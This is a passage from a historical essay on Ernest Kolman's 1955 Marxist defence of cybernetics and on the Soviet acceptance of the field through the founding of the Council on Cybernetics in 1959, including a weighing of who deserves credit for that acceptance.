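To show that information is quantitative in this sense, he describes a reader looking for a picture in a book of 1,024 pages. If the reader checks the pages one by one, the picture may be on the last of them, and by Kolman's count the search then takes 1,024 answers of "yes" or "no". Alternatively, the reader leafs through the first 512 pages. If the picture is not there, it must be in the other 512, so the reader divides those in two and leafs through one half, and so on. Each answer halves the number of pages left:

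1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

That takes ten answers, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. In the mathematicians' terms, the amount of information is log₂ 1,024 = 10 units. This amount depends only on how many answers are needed to find the picture, not on what it shows.

The example is clear but slightly misleading, because halving doesn't necessarily save the reader any work. In the worst case the reader still leafs through 512 + 256 + 128 + … + 1 = 1,023 pages. Halving reduces the number of answers needed, which would matter if someone who already knew the page were answering questions over a telegraph line.

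### Logic and switches

Kolman then connects information theory to logic. The theory needs only two answers, "yes" and "no", with nothing between them, which agrees with the old law that a statement is either true or false. He says that this agreement is no accident and uses it to defend symbolic logic, which *Voprosy filosofii* had attacked in 1950.

Kolman takes his evidence from electrical circuits. Let X be 0 if a stretch of circuit lets current through and 1 if it blocks the current, and let Y be the same for a second stretch. If the two are connected one after the other, the value for the whole is X + Y, because the current is blocked if either stretch blocks it. (Here 1 + 1 counts as 1, because the circuit is still just blocked when both stretches are.) If they are connected side by side, the value is X·Y, because the current is blocked only if both stretches block it. Logicians use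 these same rules to combine statements with "or" and "and", so an engineer wiring a ship can design its circuits on paper without building a model and trying out the variants. Kolman notes that V. I. Shestakov was the first person in the Soviet Union to work on this.

Kolman writes that many Soviet philosophers had rejected symbolic logic and information theory because they believed Western idealists' claims about these fields. He protects himself by adding that formal logic has limits and cannot deal with dialectical contradictions.

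### Analogy and the living brain

Comparing brains with machines was still the most dangerous point, and Kolman approaches it by asking whether analogy is a scientific method at all. He complains that the *Great Soviet Encyclopaedia* gave only examples of false analogies. But James Clerk Maxwell had worked out much of the theory of electromagnetism by comparing the electromagnetic field with an incompressible fluid, while insisting that electricity was not a fluid. Kolman draws three rules from such cases. The things compared remain different in kind, the analogy holds only approximately and within limits, and the likeness must come from how the things work, not from chance.

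Kolman argues that the brain and the computer meet these rules. Soviet biophysicists following Pyotr Lazarev, who published an ionic theory of nervous excitation in 1916, had shown that living tissue obeys an "all or nothing" law. Kolman traces the likeness between nerves and computers to this law, since in both, electromagnetic processes run through a network with two possible states at each point.

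Kolman then turns the charge of idealism against cybernetics' critics. He warns that denying any analogy between organic and inorganic processes often conceals "neovitalism", the belief that life needs some special non-material principle. Logically, the argument applies only to extreme opponents, since a person can share the doubts of "Materialist" without believing in a life force. It was more effective as a warning, because vitalism was a form of idealism and critics who kept objecting to the comparison now risked being called idealists themselves.

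Kolman's example of a useful analogy is memory. Psychologists give people fifty random syllables to learn and count how many they still know after some days. The averages form a curve of forgetting, which Kolman says information theory can also predict. He therefore finds "memory" the right word for the part of a computer that stores numbers, a usage some of the editors had not wanted to allow. But he says the comparison fails in one respect, because a machine's store has to behave the same way at all times, while people form logical connections even between nonsense syllables, so their memory changes as they use it. He considers information theory only a first approximation to human memory, though he thinks it could help in medical diagnosis.

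Kolman treats conditioned reflexes in the same way. He reports that an English firm rented schools an iron mouse that took 120 seconds to find its "bacon" in a maze of 25 cells on its first run and 15 seconds on its second. He calls it absurd to say that the device had acquired a conditioned reflex, but accepts that lasting electrical connections had formed in it. He suggests that an automatic telephone exchange might use the same principle to connect callers faster to the numbers they rang most often.

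### What he denied to machines

Kolman made large practical claims for computers. A forecast of the next day's weather took about two weeks to calculate by ordinary means, which made it useless, but a computer needed about two hours. Scientists had published 7,281 works on zinc in the two centuries before 1926 and another 19,431 in the next twenty years, and he thought only machines could keep so large a literature searchable.

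Kolman also uses a result from mathematics to argue that no machine could completely replace a mathematician. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that gives the right answer to every problem of a certain type. Andrei Markov, Pyotr Novikov and other Soviet mathematicians had shown that some types of problem have no algorithm, so each case has to be solved individually.

This was a cleverer limit than the usual appeals to human creativity, and it had the advantage of being a Soviet result. But the conclusion does not follow. The theorems show that no single program solves every problem of the type, but not that a human being can, and a person who works by a fixed method is under the same restriction as the machine. Kolman would also have to argue that mathematicians do not work by any fixed method, and he does not. He also says that machines can make an unproved hypothesis in number theory more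 credible but cannot decide whether it is correct. That is too strong, since a machine could refute the hypothesis by finding one counterexample. In the editors' meeting he had told Kopnin almost the opposite, that a machine with the right information could solve any problem.

His other concessions are easier for him to make. He condemns the mental testing that Soviet psychologists practised until the 1930s, the mathematical biology of Nicolas Rashevsky in Chicago, and Western talk of an "electric brain", which he attributes solely to commercial motives. He adds that employers in capitalist countries used cybernetics to frighten educated workers with the threat of unemployment. He also warns against condemning a science along with the idealist conclusions people draw from it, and cites the hostility of some Soviet philosophers to relativity and quantum physics as an example. He does not mention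 his own earlier accusations against Soviet physicists.

### Marx, Lenin and Stalin

Kolman ends the article by claiming that technology had so far extended the human hand, from the flint to the combine harvester, and was now beginning to extend the brain. He supports this with a passage from Marx's *Grundrisse*, which he translated himself from the 1939 German edition. Marx writes that nature builds no locomotives or telegraphs, and calls such machines organs of the human brain made by the human hand. Kolman comments that Marx "probably" meant that the brain could be extended within limits, as the hand could. This reading is uncertain, because most of Marx's examples are machines that move or spin things, and he may have meant only that human thought had produced them.

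The other two quotations are weaker still. Kolman cites Lenin's conjecture that something akin to sensation might lie in the foundation of all matter, to show that brains and machines share a material basis. But in the same sentence Lenin says that sensation itself occurs only in organic matter, which a critic could have used just as well. Kolman also quotes Stalin's comparison between Germany in the 1840s and Russia at the start of the twentieth century as centres of revolution. The comparison has nothing to do with computers, but in 1955 it was still awkward to condemn reasoning by analogy if Stalin had used it.

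His history of the field is also patriotic in part. He names Chernyshev, Shorin, Andronov and Kulebakin as Russian and Soviet forerunners without saying what they did, and gives the St Petersburg engineer Odhner and Aleksei Krylov prominent places in the history of calculating machines. Peters finds this history close to "outlandish" and says that it includes only two people from west of Berlin, Wiener and Rashevsky. In the Czech version, however, Kolman credits the French physicist Ampère with the word "cybernetics", traces calculating machines through Ramon Llull, Pascal and Leibniz, and cites Shannon on coding as well as Maxwell and de Broglie. Peters's own summary includes Ampère, Llull and Pascal. A translator might have added a reference or two, but is unlikely to have added the whole passage on de Broglie. The Czech text also lacks the Russian mathematician Chebyshev, whom Peters lists.

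Kolman also credits Wiener with founding cybernetics as a new and independent science, though he places him at Columbia University instead of MIT. Peters wonders whether the mistake was deliberate, because Columbia was known for its Russian studies, but it was more likely an ordinary error. Kolman adds that neither Wiener's politics nor his philosophy should decide what Soviet readers thought of cybernetics. This meant a Marxist could accept the science without having to defend Wiener's views.

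## Official acceptance and the dispute over credit, 1955–1959

### Opponents after the two articles

Soviet readers took an article in *Voprosy filosofii* as the official view, and the publishers of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* seem to have done the same. When they printed more copies of the fourth edition in 1955, they left out the entry that called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience. Pospelov considers the fight largely over at this point, while Peters describes the hostile campaign as continuing more or less unabated through the 1950s. Pospelov's dating fits the record better, since the ten or so hostile texts that historians count came out before the two defences.

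Some editors were slower to change. At the May 1955 meeting, Lyapunov complained that the abstracts journal *Matematika* was still printing unfair remarks about Wiener in its latest issue and ignoring the mathematicians' objections. The journal's own rules required neutral summaries. Pavlov's followers adapted sooner. In 1953 "Materialist" had used Pavlov as a reason to reject cybernetics altogether, but by February 1957 one of those followers, the physiologist Yuri Frolov, had written a book on cybernetics and physiology. Lyapunov's circle thought the book close to illiterate.

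Later opponents of cybernetics mostly relied on obstruction. Pospelov describes philosophers who resisted plans for a cybernetics institute, and mathematicians and physicists who thought the field attracted weak specialists looking for an easy reputation. Kolman's article did not answer this second complaint, because it had nothing to do with Marxism. The complaint was still alive in 1962, when the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn proposed that an international glossary distinguish "cybernetics active" from "cybernetics talkative".

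### Berg, Namur and automation

The most powerful supporter of cybernetics was Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio specialist who was deputy minister of defence for radio electronics from 1953 to 1957. In secret reports he described how backward the Soviet Union was in computing and the information sciences, and he mainly blamed the suppression of cybernetics. He probably exaggerated its effect, since secrecy and the military's hold on computer time had done at least as much damage. But the reports gave party officials a reason to support cybernetics that did not depend on philosophical argument.

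In June 1956 the party let a small delegation attend the first International Congress on Cybernetics at Namur in Belgium. Pospelov dates the trip to 1957, but the congress met in 1956. The delegates reported that the Soviet Union was "lagging behind the developed countries" in computer technology, as Berg also argued.

Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, had meanwhile made automation a national goal. He told the party congress in February 1956 that automation must spread from single machines to factory departments and then to fully automatic plants. Peters rightly calls these principles friendly to cybernetics, but they did not require it, since even "Materialist" had approved of computers in industry. The speech mainly helped cyberneticists by letting them present their work as a contribution to party policy.

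In October 1956 the Academy of Sciences held a session on automating production. Keldysh, Lyapunov and Shura-Bura gave a joint paper there, and the meeting assessed cybernetics favourably. In 1957 the party's main ideological journal, *Kommunist*, printed an article by the computer designer I. S. Bruk on using computers to plan the economy. In 1955 the mathematicians had only listed planning among the possible uses.

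### The books of 1958

Lyapunov and Kitov had told the editors in May 1955 that they were trying to get Wiener's *Cybernetics* published in Russian. Kitov thought it should be abridged. The translation appeared in 1958, ten years after the original, and left out any passage that readers could take as criticism of the Soviet political or economic system. A fuller edition followed in 1968. *The Human Use of Human Beings*, whose veiled attacks on the Soviet Union had worried Kolman, also came out in Russian in 1958. Modest Haase-Rapoport, a military engineer who took part in these events, writes in Pospelov and Fet's volume that Lyapunov and members of his seminar proposed both translations and that Berg supported them.

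In the same year Lyapunov launched *Problems of Cybernetics*, a series of collected papers often loosely called the first Soviet journal in the field. It ran to 41 volumes by 1984. The preface to the first volume described cybernetics as a mathematical science in its methods.

Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, disagreed. He was writing the entry on cybernetics for the *Great Soviet Encyclopaedia*, and in January 1957 he asked three younger colleagues for their views. They proposed to define cybernetics as the science of information, just as physics is the science of energy. Kolmogorov replied that one could state the theory of information and communication exactly, but that cybernetics should also keep the parts that people could so far discuss only in the language of biology, physiology or psychology.

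Kolmogorov's entry, published in 1958, opens by crediting the American Wiener with formulating the tasks of the field, which was unusual in an encyclopaedia that was supposed to stress Soviet achievements. Kolmogorov then takes up the old dispute over whether cybernetics had a right to exist as a separate science. He reduces it to the substantive question of whether communication and control in machines, organisms and groups of them have enough in common to support a single theory. He says they definitely do, though scientists had taken only the first steps towards building one. Kolman had argued much the same in 1955, when he compared cybernetics to the theory of oscillations, but by 1958 a mathematician could make the argument in a standard reference work without a philosopher's support.

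### The Council on Cybernetics

The plan for a coordinating body came from Lyapunov's circle. On 17 February 1957 twenty people met at his Moscow flat, and one of them, the mathematician Vladimir Uspensky, took notes that Pospelov and Fet print. Lyapunov thought it unrealistic to ask for a special institution but wanted someone to coordinate the work under way in many separate places. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky suggested asking for a commission under the Presidium, the Academy's governing board. He proposed that it have about five members, no money of its own and as little interference from the Presidium as possible, because otherwise, he thought, everything would become bureaucratic. Lyapunov, Kitov and the engineer Igor Poletaev were to draft the appeal.

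Berg had the rank to get such a body approved. He left the ministry at the end of 1957, and a year later the authorities let him prepare the case for a central institute of cybernetics. His consultations soon broke down. The mathematicians feared that a loose definition of the field would let in people with no mathematical training, while others, mostly from the humanities, wanted a general method for all the sciences. Berg settled for a council, which could start without staff and might later become an institute.

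Twelve people prepared the proposal, with Berg as chairman, Lyapunov as his deputy and the young scientist Mikhail Tsetlin as secretary. The others were mathematicians, engineers and two linguists, and none was a philosopher. Berg presented the report to the Presidium on 10 April 1959, and the Presidium voted unanimously to set up the Council on Cybernetics. In 1960 Berg, Lyapunov and the mathematician Sergei Yablonsky published a version of the report in a naval journal. They called for a Soviet school of cybernetics that avoided both the bourgeois error of treating machines as if they were alive and the Soviet failure to understand what cybernetics could do.

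Berg became the Council's chairman. The sources disagree about his deputies. The draft resolution names Lyapunov and A. A. Kharkevich, Haase-Rapoport names Lyapunov and the mathematician Boris Gnedenko, and Pospelov names only Yakov Khurgin, who worked on information theory. Some of them may have served at different times. Khurgin took the first paid deputy's post in 1961, when the Council had a staff of three. Before that, according to Haase-Rapoport, Lyapunov's seminar at Moscow University was in effect the Council's working office.

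The Council could protect other sciences because of its position in the Academy. The draft resolution drew on seven departments, including those for biology and for literature and language, but the Council was to submit its plan of work to the physicists and mathematicians. A biologist or linguist working on a cybernetic topic could therefore look for support outside his own department.

Geneticists needed this most, because Lysenko's followers still had great power in biology. Before the Council existed, Lyapunov gave a talk on "genetic questions of cybernetics" at his seminar in March 1956, and by the meeting at his flat he and Timofeev-Resovsky had a genetics group. The language of cybernetics let geneticists discuss heredity as the storage and transmission of information.

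Structural linguists, who study a language as a system of related signs, faced a milder form of the same problem. One of them, Igor Melchuk, said at a planning meeting in 1960 that institutes seldom supported groups whose work fell outside the usual profile. The new labels also challenged the people in charge. Baltic Worlds' *The cybernetics scare and the origins of the internet* sets "biological cybernetics" against the Lysenkoites and "cybernetic linguistics" against traditional philology. The protection had limits. The Presidium agreed in 1960 to create an Institute of Semiotics, for the study of signs, but it never opened, and Pospelov blames the philosophers.

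The party congress of 1961 endorsed cybernetics as one of the "major tools of the creation of a communist society". According to the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), a national policy of using cybernetics in management, under the Council's supervision, dates from that congress. By 1967 the Council covered as many as fifteen disciplines, including law.

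### Kolman after 1955

Kolman had little to do with this. His Czech version of the article came out in 1956. He was not among the twenty people at Lyapunov's flat or the twelve who prepared Berg's proposal, and he has no post in the draft resolution. He could have been an ordinary member of the Council, since the commission submitted the list of members separately. But he also moved to Prague in 1959, where he directed the Institute of Philosophy of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences. He stayed there until 1963.

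He continued to write about the subject. In January 1962 the Soviet popular science magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* printed his article "Can Machines Have a Psyche?" The magazine had published Kolmogorov's lecture "Automata and Life" a few months earlier.

Kolman's absence from the commission does not prove much by itself, because Kitov and Sobolev were not on it either. Sobolev had been running a mathematics institute in Siberia since 1957. The commission included no philosopher, which is stronger evidence and suggests that by 1959 the promoters of cybernetics no longer felt they needed one.

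Peters reports that some people also hold Kolman partly responsible for the Soviet Union's late start, because they believe his attacks in the 1940s kept Kolmogorov from linking biology and mathematics before Wiener did. Their view is speculative, but Kolman had himself practised the kind of ideological policing whose effects he was now helping to undo.

### Who deserves the credit

Most writers on this history favour one participant. In *Aleksey Andreevich Lyapunov*, Fet and Lyapunov's daughter, Natalia Lyapunova, give him the "decisive role" in the struggle for recognition, although their English summary reduces this to a "leading part". Flores calls Kitov the pioneer of Soviet cybernetics, and the memorial volume that Kitov's son co-edited also favours Kitov.

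Kolman had no circle of students comparable to Lyapunov's to defend his reputation. Lyapunov's students also had reason to dislike Kolman, who in 1936 had hounded Lyapunov's teacher, the mathematician Nikolai Luzin. Kolman's minor place in the participants' histories is therefore weak evidence that he mattered little. Pospelov belonged to the same milieu, so the partial credit he gives Kolman carries more weight. He writes that Kolman used the style the journal's readers were used to, and so won over the people whose job was to pass ideological judgment on the new science.

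The mathematicians have the better claim to priority. The party's science department had backed them in principle, probably by early 1954 and almost certainly before Kolman's lecture that November. When Kolman recommended their article to the editors, they were already well on the way to printing it. It had come before them at an earlier meeting, and a note on the minutes of 26 May 1955 refers to page proofs dated 14 May. Kolman may have influenced the editors before then, since he had given his lecture half a year earlier, but no document shows that he did.

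Haase-Rapoport, however, says that Kitov wrote his text for a seminar at a research institute in the second half of 1954, which would make it about as old as Kolman's lecture. No other witness dates it so late, and he may be describing a later draft. Even if he is right, Lyapunov was already defending these ideas in public in June 1954.

Haase-Rapoport also says that Kitov's text was the basis of both Kolman's article and the mathematicians'. As Kitov's colleague, he was well placed to know but not impartial. Kolman could have seen a draft of Kitov's text, and Sobolev certainly commented on Kolman's draft. But "basis" is probably too strong, because Kolman's best arguments, the comparison with the theory of oscillations and the rules for using analogies, are not in the mathematicians' article.

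Peters calls Kolman's article the "strongest witness" to the political defensibility of the mathematicians' position. This is convincing as a judgment about how the article looked to readers in 1955, since Kolman, unlike the mathematicians, could rule on what counted as materialism. Peters also quotes the historian David Holloway, who observed that the hostile image of capitalist society, once used to attack cybernetics, now served to defend it. Holloway's observation fits both Kolman's argument from the enemy's budget and the mathematicians' theory of a foreign plot, so Kolman was not alone in using this tactic.

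In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, Gerovitch (2002) treats the two defences separately, calling them the "Newspeak defense" and the "military defense". He borrows the term Newspeak from George Orwell to describe the ideological language of late Stalinist science. Kolman was fluent in it, while the mathematicians had technical knowledge and military connections. But Gerovitch attributes the larger change to Khrushchev's political thaw and to a movement of scientists who wanted to reform the Stalinist system of science, so on his account no single article could have been decisive.

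The thaw explains why the reversal came when it did, but not why cybernetics benefited so early. Stalin's death did not free genetics in the same way, and geneticists were still seeking protection in 1959. Military need explains this difference better, but it explains the timing poorly, since the military was already getting its computers during the attacks. The two explanations complement each other, because Stalin's death made a change in the official line possible and the usefulness of computers gave officials a reason to start with cybernetics.

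Pospelov goes further and argues that without the officers and their allies in the Academy, the philosophers would have held cybernetics back for decades, as happened with genetics. Decades seems too long, since cybernetics had no enemy like Lysenko's faction.

If Kolman had stayed silent, the editors would probably have found another philosopher or printed the mathematicians' article alone, perhaps with more qualifications. At the May meeting Rosenthal cut short Kopnin's objections and accepted the article. Berg's reports, the Namur delegation and Khrushchev's automation policy did not depend on Kolman either. His silence might have delayed cybernetics by some months, or at worst by a year or two.

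The loss would have mattered most for the comparison between machines and living things. The military needed computers and automatic control but had no pressing need for a theory of reflexes. Without a Marxist defence of the comparison, officials might have accepted cybernetics as a branch of engineering and left the study of the brain to Pavlov's followers for longer. But Lyapunov was already recruiting biologists. Leonid Krushinsky, a well-known specialist in animal behaviour, read the mathematicians' article before publication and fully supported it. He then joined Lyapunov's seminar, which spent eight sessions on conditioned reflexes and how to model them.
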